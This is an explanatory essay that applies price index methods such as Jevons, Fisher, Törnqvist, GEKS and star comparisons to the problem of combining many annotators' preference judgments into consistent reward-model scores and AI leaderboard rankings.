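# Building a common value scale from many annotators' comparisons with index number methods

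## The problem of turning many people's comparisons into one scale

An index number is a single figure that summarizes many ratios. Rice may cost three times as much in one country as in another, rent five times as much and bus tickets twice as much, and a price index combines those ratios into one ratio between the two countries' price levels. When economists compare many countries at once, the indexes for different pairs of countries tend to be inconsistent with one another, and a branch of index number theory deals with making them consistent. Developers of AI systems face the same kind of problem when they collect many people's judgments about which outputs are better and try to combine them into one scale of value.

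*On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, Lambert's lecture on training language models from human feedback, gives the example of two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, one written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the other by ChatGPT in February 2025. There is no answer key for which poem is better, but people can usually say which of two poems they prefer long before they could write a good one, so developers show people such pairs and record their choices. Annotators are the people who compare or score items, though a model can also serve as the judge. An item is anything they compare or score, whether a single answer or a whole model.

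Training needs a number for every answer the model produces, including answers that no annotator has seen. Developers therefore use the annotators' recorded choices to fit a reward model, a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number, with higher numbers for the kinds of answers annotators preferred. The language model then learns to produce answers that score highly. As Lambert observes, this one number has to combine helpfulness, honesty, tone, length and taste, and it is also affected by the annotator's culture and the interface they used. Public rankings also need a single number for each model. Arena built its leaderboard from site visitors' comparisons of two models' answers. By Lambert's account, it reached about $100 million in annualized revenue in 2026, within eight months of starting to sell evaluations to companies.

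The smallest version of the problem has three answers, compared here by three annotators. One annotator judges answer B to be worth twice as much as answer A. Another judges C to be worth twice as much as B. The third compares A and C directly and judges C to be worth twice as much as A. No annotator has contradicted themselves, and all three judgments are consistent with ranking C above B and B above A. But no three numbers reproduce all the judgments. If A is 1, the first two judgments make B 2 and C 4, while the direct comparison makes C 2.

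### Transitivity and base invariance

Write I(A,B) for the worth of B relative to A, combined from however many annotators judged that pair. Index theorists call such a two-way figure a bilateral index. A set of bilateral indexes is transitive when, for any three items,

I(A,C) = I(A,B) × I(B,C).

In the three-response example, the left side is 2 and the right side is 4. Research on decision-making also uses this condition, and *A characterization of the Logarithmic Least Squares Method* (2017) calls a table of ratio comparisons "consistent" when the condition holds throughout the table.

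Indexes fit on a single scale exactly when they are transitive. If every item has a value v, and each index is a ratio of two values, so that I(A,B) = v(B)/v(A), then the middle item's value cancels when two indexes are multiplied, and transitivity holds. Conversely, if the indexes are transitive, one can set any item's value to 1 and give every other item its index relative to that one. The ratios of these values then reproduce every index in the table.

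This is a stronger requirement than the one in voting, where the comparisons only need to produce a consistent order. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter on merging preferences, describes how even that can fail in the Condorcet paradox, where majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. In the three-response example, the order is consistent and only the sizes conflict. Such conflicts are not always mistakes. Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, argue that loops of this kind can be an inherent feature of a group's preferences, and that even one person who judges by several criteria can produce them.

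Taking logarithms simplifies the condition, because the logarithm of a product is a sum. The condition becomes log I(A,C) = log I(A,B) + log I(B,C), and each log index is the difference between two items' log values. "Twice as good" and "half as good" become equal steps in opposite directions. With logarithms to base 2, the example's judgments from A to B, from B to C and from A to C are each one step up. Going from A to B to C and back to A should sum to 0, but here it sums to 1. Reward models already use a log scale. Most are based on the Bradley-Terry model, in which the odds that annotators prefer one item to another equal the ratio of the items' scores, and the reward is the logarithm of the score.

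A developer could escape the clash by naming one answer the reference item and using only the comparisons with it. The resulting numbers fit together by construction, but they depend on the choice of reference item. In this table each row is rescaled so that A counts as 1:

| Reference item | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 2 | B and C tie ahead of A |
| B | 1 | 2 | 4 | C, then B, then A |
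| C | 1 | 1 | 2 | C ahead of A and B, which tie |

Results are base invariant when the relative value of any two items is the same whichever item is the reference. Changing the reference may change only the unit, which adds the same constant to every logarithmic value. This property is separate from transitivity. Every row of the table is transitive, but the relative values differ between rows. The three raw judgments give no item a special role as the base, but they are not transitive. *Axiomatic and Economic Approaches to International Comparisons* (Diewert, 1999) describes base invariance as a kind of fairness test, since it gives every country the same role. In a ranking of AI models, the practical worry is that the choice of baseline model partly determines the result.

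### Choices, scores and ratios

Annotators rarely give ratios, although the example assumed that they do. Jiang and colleagues allow the strength of someone's preference for one item over another to be measured by the difference between scores, the ratio of scores or only the ordering. These measures contain very different amounts of information about the size of the preference.

Most preference data consist of binary choices. Lambert reports that even when annotators grade their comparisons, almost everyone reduces the grades to a chosen and a rejected answer before training. A single choice shows which answer an annotator prefers, but not by how much. With many choices on the same pair, the Bradley-Terry model infers the size of the preference from how often each answer is chosen. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) object in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that this frequency doesn't measure importance.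 Nearly everyone prefers an answer without an obvious spelling error to the same answer with it, and sound medical advice to dangerous advice, so the model would treat the two improvements as equally large. Real datasets also tend to contain only one comparison of any given pair, which leaves no frequency to observe. A reward model reduces this second problem by pooling evidence from similar answers, but pooling doesn't separate frequency from importance. Having many annotators adds another ambiguity, because a 90% majority shows how many people prefer an answer but not how much any of them cares.

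Whitfill and Slocum also prove that no algorithm that uses only choices can always find the most preferred model. In their example, one model wins on two of three prompts, by improvements worth 0.2 each. Its rival wins on the third by correcting a medical error, an improvement worth 100, so counting wins selects the wrong model. Their theorem concerns only the developer's preference, so disagreement among annotators is an additional problem.

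Scores on a personal scale carry more information than a bare choice of the better answer. An annotator may rate one answer from 1 to 5, or grade a pair; the early work on Claude used an eight-point scale with no option for a tie. For one annotator, a gap between 5 and 2 probably means more than a gap between 5 and 4. But such a scale has no fixed zero and no shared unit. If the points 1 to 5 are relabelled 0 to 4, an answer that scored 4 against another's 2 goes from "twice as good" to "three times as good", though the annotator's judgement is the same. A strict annotator's 3 may mean the same as a generous one's 5. Even for the same person, the step from 1 to 2 may not equal the step from 4 to 5.

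Ratio judgments give the size of a preference directly. They are the normal input to the analytic hierarchy process, a method for structured decisions in which each entry gives how many times as important one object is as another (*On Intensity of Preference Rank Reversal in the AHP*, 2025). A ratio has no unit, so index number methods apply to it without conversion. But an annotator who calls one poem "twice as good" as another is assuming a zero point, a poem with no value, and may not have one in mind. One person's "twice" may also express the same feeling as another's "ten times".

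Money is a possible compromise. Whitfill and Slocum had five labelers state how much they would pay to replace one answer with another, for more than 25,000 pairs, and the labelers reported that this took roughly 6–10% longer than plain choices. A payment for moving from A to B is a difference, not a ratio, so payments along a path should add up, like the logarithms above. Training on the payments cut the squared error in predicting unseen payments by about 56%, compared with training on choices alone. Some of that improvement is expected, because only the model trained on payments had seen the kind of label being tested. The payments were hypothetical, and Whitfill and Slocum still divide each labeler's amounts by that labeler's standard deviation, which suggests that a stated dollar is not quite the same unit for every labeler.

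### The same problem in international prices

Comparing price levels across countries poses the same problem. Each country has thousands of prices in its own currency, and a good that is cheap in one may be expensive in another. Market exchange rates do not supply a common unit. In *True Multilateral Indexes for International Comparisons of Purchasing Power and Real Income*, Neary (1997) points out that transport costs and other barriers keep prices from equalising across borders. Comparisons at exchange rates therefore make rich economies, where prices are high, look larger than they are.

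Statisticians start instead from the price relative, which is the price of a good in one country divided by its price in another. If a kilo of one variety of rice costs 60 rupees in India and 2 dollars in the United States, its price relative is 30 rupees to the dollar. Statisticians combine the price relatives for many goods into a purchasing power parity, or PPP. Kravis and Lipsey define it as the number of units of a currency that buy the same amount of goods as one unit of the reference currency.

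The methodology pages of the World Bank's *ICP 2021* give an example with three economies and two kinds of rice. The parity between each pair of economies is the geometric mean of the two price relatives (the square root of their product). If every economy prices both kinds, the parities are automatically transitive, but gaps in the data break transitivity. Suppose one variety sells only in countries A and B and costs twice as much in B, another sells only in B and C and costs twice as much in C, and a third sells only in A and C and costs twice as much in C. All three parities are then 2, although the first two imply that the third should be 4, which is the same clash that the three annotators produced. Weighting can break transitivity even when the prices are complete, because the weights for each pair of countries reflect that pair's own spending pattern. This is why Diewert holds that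 two-country methods cannot simply be extended to many countries, since the ranking of countries changes with the base country. He adds that giving one country a special role is usually politically unacceptable.

The idea of purchasing power parity goes back to scholars at Salamanca in the 1500s, and the Swedish economist Gustav Cassel gave it a modern definition in 1918. The British economist Colin Clark made the first large set of estimates in 1940, for the United States and 52 other economies. According to the history pages of the World Bank's *ICP 2021*, Clark compared each of the others with the United States, which made that country the reference item. In 1968 the United Nations Statistical Office and the University of Pennsylvania launched what is now the International Comparison Program (ICP), the worldwide effort to collect prices and compute parities. Kravis and colleagues published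 the results of its 1970 comparison of ten economies in 1975, and Diewert credits them with the term "base-country invariance". The 1993 round produced no global comparison because the organisers found it virtually impossible to link the regions.

The World Bank's *Global purchasing power parities data released for 2021* (2024) reports the latest completed round, the tenth, which covers 176 economies for the year 2021. The United Nations expects results for 2024 in 2027. To make its parities transitive, the program relies largely on the Gini-Éltető-Köves-Szulc (GEKS) method, which averages the direct comparison of two countries with the indirect comparisons through every other country. The questions-and-answers page of the World Bank's *International Comparison Program* warns against strict rankings because uncertainty in the data and methods makes small differences between countries unreliable,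 and AI leaderboards call for the same caution.

### Two ways to carry the method over

Price comparison has two dimensions, countries and goods. Preference data also have two, items and annotators, and either can correspond to the countries.

| In price comparison | With items as countries | With annotators as countries |
|---|---|---|
| Country | Item | Annotator |
| Good | Annotator | Item |
| Price relative | One annotator's ratio between two items | Ratio of two annotators' scores for one item |
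| Purchasing power parity | Worth of one item relative to another | Conversion rate between two annotators' scales |

Suppose one annotator gives three answers 10, 20 and 40 points, and another gives the same answers 1, 2 and 4. If the answers are treated as countries, each annotator supplies a price relative of 2 between the first answer and the second, and the aim is a consistent set of values for the answers. The annotators' units cancel, just as a price relative is the same whether rice is sold by the kilo or by the pound. If the annotators are treated as countries, each annotator's points are a separate currency, and the aim is to make their scales comparable. The first annotator gives every answer ten times as many points as the second does, so the parity is 10. Base invariance then means that no single annotator's scale becomes the standard for everyone else.

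The data limit whether we can treat items or annotators as countries. In the three-response example, we can treat only the items this way, because each annotator gave one ratio about a different pair. The annotators have no scores to convert and no judgment in common, like countries that sell none of the same goods.

Writers on either preference data or price indexes seldom draw this parallel. Jiang and colleagues come closest, with an example in which currencies are the items and the logarithms of exchange rates are the comparisons. Whitfill and Slocum borrow a way of asking questions from economics, but not a way of merging the answers. No published work seems to apply GEKS by name to reward models, so both correspondences rest on shared algebra, and they are weakest where prices and opinions differ in kind. People actually pay prices, and statisticians can base weights on national accounts,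 which record how much each country spends on each group of goods, but there is no such record for an annotator's judgment that something is "twice as good."

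## Combining several annotators' judgments of the same pair

Here, items take the place of countries and annotators take the place of goods. The smallest task is to merge several annotators' ratios for one pair of items into a single bilateral index. Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot about mould in a flat. Annotator 1 judges answer B to be worth 4 times as much as answer A, while annotator 2 judges the two to be worth the same. The index for B relative to A should lie between 1 and 4, and where it lies depends on the formula.

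Two formulas give every annotator equal weight. The Italian economist Carli proposed the arithmetic mean of the ratios in 1764, now called the Carli index, which is 2.5 here. The English economist Jevons proposed their geometric mean (the nth root of the product of n ratios) in 1865, now called the Jevons index, which is 2 here.

Other formulas use weights. In a price comparison, a good's weight is its share of a country's spending, so the same good can have a larger weight in one country than in another. The nearest counterpart for annotators is each annotator's share of the total weight on an item, which a developer has to choose. If answer A is mostly medical advice and answer B is mostly about tenancy law, the developer might give a doctor three quarters of the weight on A but only a quarter on B.

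In the table, annotator 1 is that doctor, with a weight of 0.75 at A and 0.25 at B. Annotator 2 has the remaining weight, 0.25 at A and 0.75 at B. N is the number of annotators, r is one annotator's ratio of B to A, and w(A) and w(B) are that annotator's weights at the two items.

| Index | How it merges the ratios | Formula | B relative to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carli | Arithmetic mean, equal weights | sum of r/N | 2.5 |
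| Jevons | Geometric mean, equal weights | product of r^(1/N) | 2 |
| Laspeyres | Arithmetic mean, weights at A | sum of w(A) × r | 3.25 |
| Paasche | Harmonic mean, weights at B | 1 / (sum of w(B)/r) | 1.23 |
| Fisher | Geometric mean of Laspeyres and Paasche | √(Laspeyres × Paasche) | 2 |
| Törnqvist | Geometric mean, weights averaged over A and B | product of r^((w(A)+w(B))/2) | 2 |

Statisticians usually explain the Laspeyres and Paasche indexes with shopping baskets. For household consumption, as Balk (2001) explains in *Aggregation Methods in International Comparisons*, the Laspeyres index compares the cost of the base country's basket at the other country's prices with its cost at the base country's prices. The Paasche index makes the same comparison for the other country's basket. Annotators have no baskets, so the table gives the equivalent formulas in terms of weights. For the Törnqvist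 index, Diewert and Shimizu (2025), in *Challenges in Consumer Price Index Construction*, recount an argument by the economist Theil that applies to annotators almost unchanged. We draw annotators at random, using the weights at A as probabilities, and find the average logarithm of their ratios. We then do the same with the weights at B. There is no reason to prefer one average over the other, so we take their midpoint, which is the logarithm of the Törnqvist index.

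Diewert reported in 1999 that a consensus had formed among economists that the Fisher index is probably the best formula for comparing two countries. It is the only one that passes all 21 tests on Diewert and Shimizu's main list. But many of those tests concern the quantities people buy, and annotators don't buy anything, so this argument only partly applies to their judgments. The Törnqvist index, by contrast, can be computed from ratios and weights alone.

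### The reversal test

A developer could just as well ask how much A is worth relative to B. If B is worth twice as much as A, the answer should be one half. Index theorists call this requirement the time reversal test when they compare two periods, and Balk calls the version for places the country reversal property. The economist Irving Fisher defended it in 1922 by pointing out that if sugar cost twice as much in 1918 as in 1913, it must have cost half as much in 1913 as in 1918.

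The Carli index, which is the arithmetic mean of the ratios, can give contradictory results when the direction of comparison is reversed. Suppose one annotator judges B to be worth 2 times A and another judges it to be worth 1/2 times A. The mean ratio of B to A is 1.25, which makes B worth 25% more than A. The ratios of A to B are 1/2 and 2, so their mean is also 1.25, which makes A worth 25% more than B. The geometric mean is 1 in both directions.

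This error always has the same sign. Diewert (2021), in *Elementary Indexes*, shows that the Carli index multiplied by its reverse is never below 1, and is above 1 whenever the ratios differ. He also shows that the Carli index exceeds the Jevons index by approximately the mean ratio times half the variance of the ratios' proportional deviations from that mean. For the ratios 2 and 1/2, this gives 0.225, against a true excess of 0.25. With annotators, the Carli index therefore overstates the value of the item on top of the ratio, and does so more when annotators disagree more. If a developer always put the new model on top, the index would overstate its value most on the questions that divide people most. Eurostat does not allow the Carli index in the lowest-level calculations of its harmonised consumer price index, because it fails the time reversal test.

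The Laspeyres and Paasche indexes fail the test too, since swapping A and B in one gives the reciprocal of the other. In the example, the Laspeyres index puts B at 3.25 times A starting from A, but at 1.23 times A starting from B. Diewert and Shimizu write that the Dutch economist Pierson was so upset that common formulas failed the test that he proposed giving up index numbers. The Fisher, Jevons and Törnqvist indexes pass.

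### The case for the geometric mean

Passing the reversal test does not settle on one formula. János Aczél and Thomas Saaty, who created the analytic hierarchy process, went further in 1983 and proved that four conditions together leave only the geometric mean. Saaty (1999) restates the result in *The Seven Pillars of the Analytic Hierarchy Process*:

- Separability: each person's judgment goes through the same function, and a continuous operation then combines the results. The operation must be associative (grouping does not matter) and cancellative (equal results from a shared input imply that the other inputs were equal).
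- Unanimity: if everyone gives the same ratio, that is the merged ratio.
- Homogeneity: if everyone's ratio becomes u times as large, so does the merged ratio.
- Reciprocity: merging everyone's reciprocals gives the reciprocal of the merged ratio.

The first three conditions allow only the geometric mean and the power means. A power mean raises each ratio to some power p, averages the results and takes the pth root, so p = 1 gives the Carli index and p = −1 the harmonic mean. Reciprocity rules out the power means, because merging the reciprocals with power p gives the reciprocal of the mean with power −p, and the means with powers p and −p differ unless all the ratios are equal. Requiring reciprocity for just one set of unequal judgments therefore excludes every power mean.

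*My part is bigger than yours* (2024) compares homogeneity to converting kilograms to pounds and notes that weighted arithmetic and weighted geometric means both satisfy it. Homogeneity therefore doesn't determine which type of mean to use. If each person's judgment may be transformed by a different function, Aczél and Claudi Alsina's extension of the theorem leads to a weighted geometric mean, but it doesn't determine each person's weight.

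Diewert reaches the same formula in a different way. He checks five unweighted indexes against twelve tests, and only the Jevons index passes all of them. One of the tests, which he himself calls suspect, corresponds to requiring that the index stay the same when annotators swap their scores for B among themselves. The Jevons index passes this test because it equals the geometric mean of the scores for B divided by the geometric mean of the scores for A. The drawback is that it doesn't distinguish agreement from disagreement that cancels out. For example, ratios of 4 and 1/4 give the same index as ratios of 1 and 1.

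Separability is the condition most open to dispute. With an odd number of annotators, the median satisfies the other three conditions but is not separable, because one person's influence depends on the others' judgments. This dependence can be an advantage. *Aggregating Individual Judgments and Priorities with the Analytic Hierarchy Process* (Forman and Peniwati, 1996) gives an example in which two people judge one option twice as good as another, while a third judges the other option 99 times as good. The geometric mean puts the third person's preferred option ahead by a factor of 2.91, while the median puts the majority's ahead. The median is better if the 99 is a slip or an exaggeration, but the geometric mean is better if only the third person noticed a dangerous dosage in an answer.

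### When the merged ratios fit together

Merging annotators' judgments can create inconsistency even if every annotator is consistent and judges every pair. Suppose three annotators value A, B and C at (1, 2, 4), (2, 4, 1) and (4, 1, 2). Two of the three judge B to be worth twice as much as A, two judge C to be worth twice as much as B, and two judge A to be worth twice as much as C. The median ratio is 2 for each step, so multiplying the ratios from A to B to C and back to A gives 8 instead of 1. This is a version of the Condorcet paradox with ratios instead of rankings. The Carli index gives about 1.42 for each step and about 2.84 for the round trip.

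The geometric mean gives 1 for each step, and it is transitive whenever the same annotators judge all the pairs with fixed weights. To see why, let v(A), v(B) and v(C) be one annotator's values, and let w be that annotator's weight. The weights sum to 1 and do not depend on the item. The merged index is

I(A,B) = product over annotators of (v(B)/v(A))^w.

Multiply this by I(B,C). For each annotator, the product contains (v(B)/v(A))^w × (v(C)/v(B))^w, in which v(B) cancels and leaves (v(C)/v(A))^w. The product over all annotators is then I(A,C), as transitivity requires. In logarithms, each item has a merged value

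V(A) = sum over annotators of w × log v(A),

and log I(A,B) = V(B) − V(A).

The geometric mean adds no inconsistency beyond the annotators' own. The cycle gap is the sum of the log comparisons around a closed loop, and it is zero for a consistent annotator. The cycle gap of the merged comparisons is the weighted average of the annotators' gaps, so opposite errors tend to cancel.

With the geometric mean, a developer can average each item's scores across annotators and then take ratios, or take each annotator's ratios and then average them pair by pair. The same algebra shows that the results are identical. With the arithmetic mean, the order can matter. Suppose the two annotators from the mould example also judge a third answer, C. Annotator 1 values A, B and C at 1, 4 and 1, and annotator 2 values each at 1. Averaging the scores first gives 2.5 for B and 1 for C, so C is worth 0.4 times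 as much as B. Averaging the two ratios of C to B, 1/4 and 1, gives 0.625.

Averaging the scores and then taking the ratio of the averages gives the price index that the French economist Dutot proposed in 1738. It is transitive and passes the reversal test, so those two properties alone don't single out the geometric mean. But Dutot's index depends on the units each annotator uses. If one annotator scores A and B at 10 and 20 and another scores them at 4 and 2, the averages are 7 and 11, so B ranks higher. If the second annotator multiplies both scores by 10, the averages become 25 and 20, and A ranks higher, though neither annotator has changed their mind. The Jevons index, which is the geometric mean of the annotators' ratios, is 1 in both cases.

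The order of steps can still matter if a geometric mean is only one of several steps. Forman and Peniwati describe three people who compare two options on three equally important criteria. When each person's results are averaged over the criteria, all three people prefer the second option. But if a geometric mean first merges their judgments on each criterion and an arithmetic mean then combines the criteria, the first option wins by about 0.53 to 0.47. A few extreme judgments, like the 99 above, cause the reversal. Forman and Peniwati recommend merging judgments first when a group acts as one body, and merging each person's final priorities when members have different value systems. Their advice therefore favours working out each person's scale first when annotators disagree about values.

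Csató (2017), in *Characterization of the row geometric mean ranking with a group consensus axiom*, requires as an axiom that merging judgments preserve such unanimous rankings. The row geometric mean, which scores an item by the geometric mean of its ratios to all the items, satisfies this axiom, but adding up the ratios does not. In Csató's example, both people's sums put item 2 ahead of item 1, by 10.25 to 9 and by 6 to 5.25, but after their judgments are merged with a geometric mean, the sums put item 1 ahead by 6 to 5. Barzilai and colleagues' earlier axioms, from 1987, required that merging the judgments and then scoring give the same values as scoring each person's judgments and then merging the scores. *A characterization of the Logarithmic Least Squares Method* calls this "not a simple condition immediately to adopt". It is at least practical for developers, because they don't have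 to defend an arbitrary order of operations.

### Missing judgments

The proof needs the same annotators on every pair. The three-response example has one annotator per pair:

| Annotator | B relative to A | C relative to B | C relative to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | no judgment | no judgment |
| 2 | no judgment | 2 | no judgment |
| 3 | no judgment | no judgment | 2 |

The cancellation fails because the B in the first column is annotator 1's B, and the B in the next column is annotator 2's.

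These gaps could hide complete agreement about A and C. Suppose annotator 1 would value A, B and C at 1, 2 and 2, and annotator 2 would value them at 1, 1 and 2. Then everyone thinks C is worth twice as much as A, and the route through B gives 4 only because the developer asked each of the first two annotators about the step they consider large. If both would instead value the answers at 1, 2 and 4, the geometric mean of everyone's judgments of A and C would put C at about 3.17 times A. The data fit both cases, so GEKS can produce a consistent scale from them but cannot recover the missing opinions.

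One option is to keep only the annotators who judged every item, but in most preference datasets that would leave nobody. Another is to define items more broadly. Diewert reports a study of Finnish shop data by Koskimäki and Ylä-Jarkko, who tried to match purchases in 2000 with the same products in 1998. They could match everything when they used broad product groups for the whole country, but only 61.7% of the value sold when they used 1,028 products in 338 separate shops. Annotators' coverage should follow a similar pattern, since few people will have judged the same two answers but many will have judged answers from the same two models. The drawback is that the value of a whole model is much less clearly defined than the value of one answer.

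### Weights that change from item to item

Complete coverage is not enough if the weights vary. In the earlier example, annotator 1, the doctor, values A, B and C at 1, 4 and 1, while annotator 2 values all three at 1. The doctor's weight is 0.75 at A and 0.25 at B, and we can set it to 0.5 at C, which is half medical and half legal. Annotator 2 gets the remaining weight in each case.

For each pair, the Törnqvist index averages the doctor's weights at the two items, which gives 0.5 for A and B, 0.375 for B and C, and 0.625 for C and A. The steps from A to B, from B to C and from C to A are then

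4^0.5 × (1/4)^0.375 × 1^0.625 = 2 × 0.595 × 1 ≈ 1.19.

Both annotators consider A and C equally good, and the direct comparison agrees. Yet going through B makes C worth 19% more than A. The doctor's rise from A to B counts at a weight of 0.5 and the equal fall from B to C at only 0.375, so part of the rise remains. The other formulas do this on the same data:

| Index | C relative to B | Round trip A-B-C-A |
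|---|---|---|
| Carli | 0.63 | 1.56 |
| Jevons | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Laspeyres | 0.81 | 2.64 |
| Paasche | 0.40 | 0.49 |
| Fisher | 0.57 | 1.14 |
| Törnqvist | 0.59 | 1.19 |

The Fisher index comes a little closer to 1 than the Törnqvist here, but neither is transitive. Irving Fisher thought that only formulas with constant weights could be perfectly transitive, but he did not consider this a reason to use them. He argued that comparing the United States with England requires different weights from comparing it with France. A developer who wants the doctor to count for more on medical answers has the same reason to accept some intransitivity and repair it afterwards. The alternative is to give each annotator one weight for the whole evaluation. In this example, using the doctor's average weight of 0.5 throughout turns the Törnqvist index into the Jevons index and makes it transitive, but the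 doctor then counts as much on tenancy law as on asthma.

### Where ratios stop making sense

Taking the geometric mean of annotators' ratios assumes positive values. If one annotator considers B worthless and A valuable, their ratio of B to A is 0, and so is the geometric mean, whatever the other annotators think. If A is the worthless one, the ratio is undefined. Price statisticians have the same problem with goods that are free in one period, and Diewert says that the Jevons index then has to leave the good out. Leaving out an annotator for one pair means that different pairs are based on different sets of annotators, which can make the indexes intransitive again. Replacing the zero with a small number is no safer, because the result depends heavily on the number chosen. In Forman and Peniwati's figures, the geometric mean of 0.1 and 9.9 is 0.995, while that of 0.01 and 9.99 is 0.316.

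Negative values cause worse problems, and they can arise because an annotator may reasonably think that a dangerous answer is worth less than no answer. If A is worth −2 and B is worth −4, the ratio of B to A is 2, which makes the more harmful answer look twice as good. International comparisons also contain negative quantities, such as imports, but Balk assumes that the total value stays positive, so they cause no trouble in the ratios of totals. A negative value in a single annotator's judgment is not added to a larger positive total, so it enters the ratio directly.

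Forman and Peniwati rule out the geometric mean for scores without a natural zero, because it requires meaningful ratios. Suppose two annotators score A at 1 and 5 on a five-point scale, and B at 2 and 3. B has the higher geometric mean, because 2 × 3 is more than 1 × 5. If the same five boxes were numbered from 6 to 10, the scores would be 6 and 10 for A and 7 and 8 for B. A would then have the higher mean, because 6 × 10 is more than 7 × 8.

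Verbal grades have a similar weakness. One of Csató's axioms requires the ranking to be the same whether "weakly preferred" and "strongly preferred" count as 2 and 3 or as 4 and 9. The geometric mean satisfies this axiom because squaring every ratio squares the mean. But other codes can change the winner. If one annotator strongly prefers B and two weakly prefer A, then A wins with codes of 2 and 3 but loses with codes of 2 and 5.

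If the steps on a scale have equal meaning, a developer can average the annotators' score differences instead of multiplying their ratios, and the scale then doesn't need a meaningful zero. With fixed weights and full coverage, the results are transitive for the same reason that averaged log ratios are. Rewards from a Bradley-Terry model are already logarithms, so negative rewards cause no difficulty and simply correspond to scores below 1 on the ratio scale. The annotators' scores still need a common unit, because an annotator who spreads scores from 0 to 100 will outweigh one who stays between 40 and 60, even if both feel equally strongly.

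## Comparing every item with one reference item

A developer can remove the clashes between merged ratios by naming one reference item and comparing the other items with each other only through it. Index theorists call this the star method, because a diagram of the comparisons has the reference item at the centre and a line to each of the others. If R is the reference item, the worth of C relative to B is

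I(R,C) / I(R,B).

An answer worth 3 times the reference then counts as twice as good as one worth 1.5 times the reference, even if no one has compared the two directly.

The main attraction of a star is that it needs fewer comparisons. As Hill (1999) points out in *International Comparisons Using Spanning Trees*, n items form n(n−1)/2 pairs, but a star uses only n−1 of them. For 22 items, that is 21 comparisons instead of 231. The results are also transitive if one base is used for all the comparisons. Neary lists the star among the methods that fail transitivity, but that is true only if every country takes a turn as the base. It is harder to answer his other objection, that there is "little justification for privileging one country in this way."

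### How the choice of reference item changes the result

In the three-response example, using A as the reference makes B and C tie, and using C makes A and B tie. With B as the reference, A, B and C are worth 1/2, 1 and 2. Each time, the star leaves out one annotator's judgment. It reproduces the other two exactly and puts the whole disagreement on the one left out, whereas GEKS spreads the disagreement over all three.

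The size of the change follows from the cycle gap. Suppose the developer moves the reference from R to S, using an index that passes the reversal test. The worth of C relative to R used to be I(R,C), and it is now I(R,S) × I(S,C). Dividing the new figure by the old one gives

I(R,S) × I(S,C) × I(C,R),

which is the round trip from R through S and C back to R. In logarithms, the change is exactly the cycle gap of that triangle. The gap in the example is one doubling, so moving the reference from A to B doubles C's worth relative to A.

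The same arithmetic applies to Hill's figures on real prices in 24 rich and middle-income countries in 1990. The direct Fisher index between the United States and Ireland is 0.710 Irish pounds to the dollar. With Turkey as the reference country, the indexes are 1,481 lira to the dollar and 0.434 pounds to 1,000 lira, which multiply to 0.643 pounds to the dollar. Irish prices therefore look about 10% higher when the United States is the reference country. The difference for Luxembourg is 8%, while Switzerland's figure is the same either way. The United States and Turkey are an unusually mismatched pair, so the results would probably differ less between two more similar reference countries.

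Diewert shows that the choice of base makes no difference if the bilateral index is already transitive. With annotators, this happens when consistent people judge every pair and the developer merges their ratios using a geometric mean with fixed weights. A star then gives the same answer as all the pairs would, for much less work. But the star's own data can't show whether this condition holds, because a star has no closed loops and therefore no cycle gap to measure. To check, the developer needs at least a few comparisons between items other than the reference.

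### Fixed baselines in AI evaluation

AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, two popular benchmarks for chatbots, both use star designs. For each prompt, a language model compares the evaluated model's answer with one from a fixed baseline model and picks the better one. A model's score is its win rate against the baseline. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts and uses GPT-4-Turbo as its baseline.

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested whether comparing every model with one reference model is safe. They took 20 models from the AlpacaEval leaderboard and used GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo as judges. Each judge saw every pair of answers in both orders, and Xu and colleagues averaged the resulting probabilities. They picked four sets of three models, with large or small differences in quality, and counted the prompts on which the three verdicts did not fit any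 single ranking. The table gives the share of such prompts, first counting any probability between 47.5% and 52.5% as a tie and then without ties.

| Three models | GPT-4-Turbo, with ties | GPT-4-Turbo, without ties | GPT-3.5-Turbo, with ties | GPT-3.5-Turbo, without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far apart | 3.98% | 0.25% | 21.37% | 1.12% |
| Best one well ahead, other two close | 5.96% | 1.24% | 22.48% | 0.25% |
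| Best two close, third well behind | 3.98% | 0.99% | 22.86% | 1.86% |
| All close | 8.45% | 2.86% | 20.87% | 1.99% |

The figures with ties probably overstate the problem. If A beats B 52% of the time, and B beats C equally often, both comparisons count as ties. A should then beat C about 54% of the time, which counts as a win. This counts as a failure in the table, even though a single scale fits all three probabilities. The high figures for GPT-3.5-Turbo are also partly due to position bias, where the verdict depends on which answer comes first. This affected at least one of the three comparisons on more than 96% of prompts, and averaging the two orders turned many of the model's verdicts into ties.

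Newer judges still produce real cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a study of long answers to questions, found cycles in 4.7% of cases for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. Asking a judge to reason first doesn't necessarily make its verdicts more transitive. When Xu and colleagues did this with GPT-4-Turbo on the three closely matched models, its position bias fell, but the number of prompts with intransitive verdicts (ties included) rose from 68 to 153 out of 805.

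Cycles became much rarer when Xu and colleagues averaged over prompts. They found none in the 20 models' overall win rates with GPT-4-Turbo as judge, but one appeared when they used a single verdict per prompt with the answers in random order. Even without cycles, the sizes of the win rates can be inconsistent. GPT-4-Turbo won 50% of its comparisons with GPT-4o, which won 68% against Claude 3 Opus. GPT-4-Turbo should then also win 68% against Claude 3 Opus, but it won 72%. Its odds were therefore 2.57 instead of 2.13, and multiplying the odds from GPT-4-Turbo to Claude 3 Opus to GPT-4o and back gives 1.21 instead of 1.

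Xu and colleagues then ranked the models 20 times, using a different model as the baseline each time. Only 20% of the models had the same rank every time, and on average 61% had the same rank in any two of the rankings. Exact rank is a strict criterion, because a model that rises three places pushes three others down by one. Some of the movement may also be noise between models of nearly equal quality. Still, leaderboards publish exact ranks, and most of those ranks would change with some other baseline.

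### Comparing more pairs

As a remedy, Xu and colleagues propose a round-robin tournament, in which the judge compares every pair of models and a Bradley-Terry model turns the results into scores. They checked the rankings against human votes on Chatbot Arena using Kendall's correlation, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. With a correction for judges' tendency to favour long answers, the correlation was 82.1% for AlpacaEval and 86.3% for the round robin.

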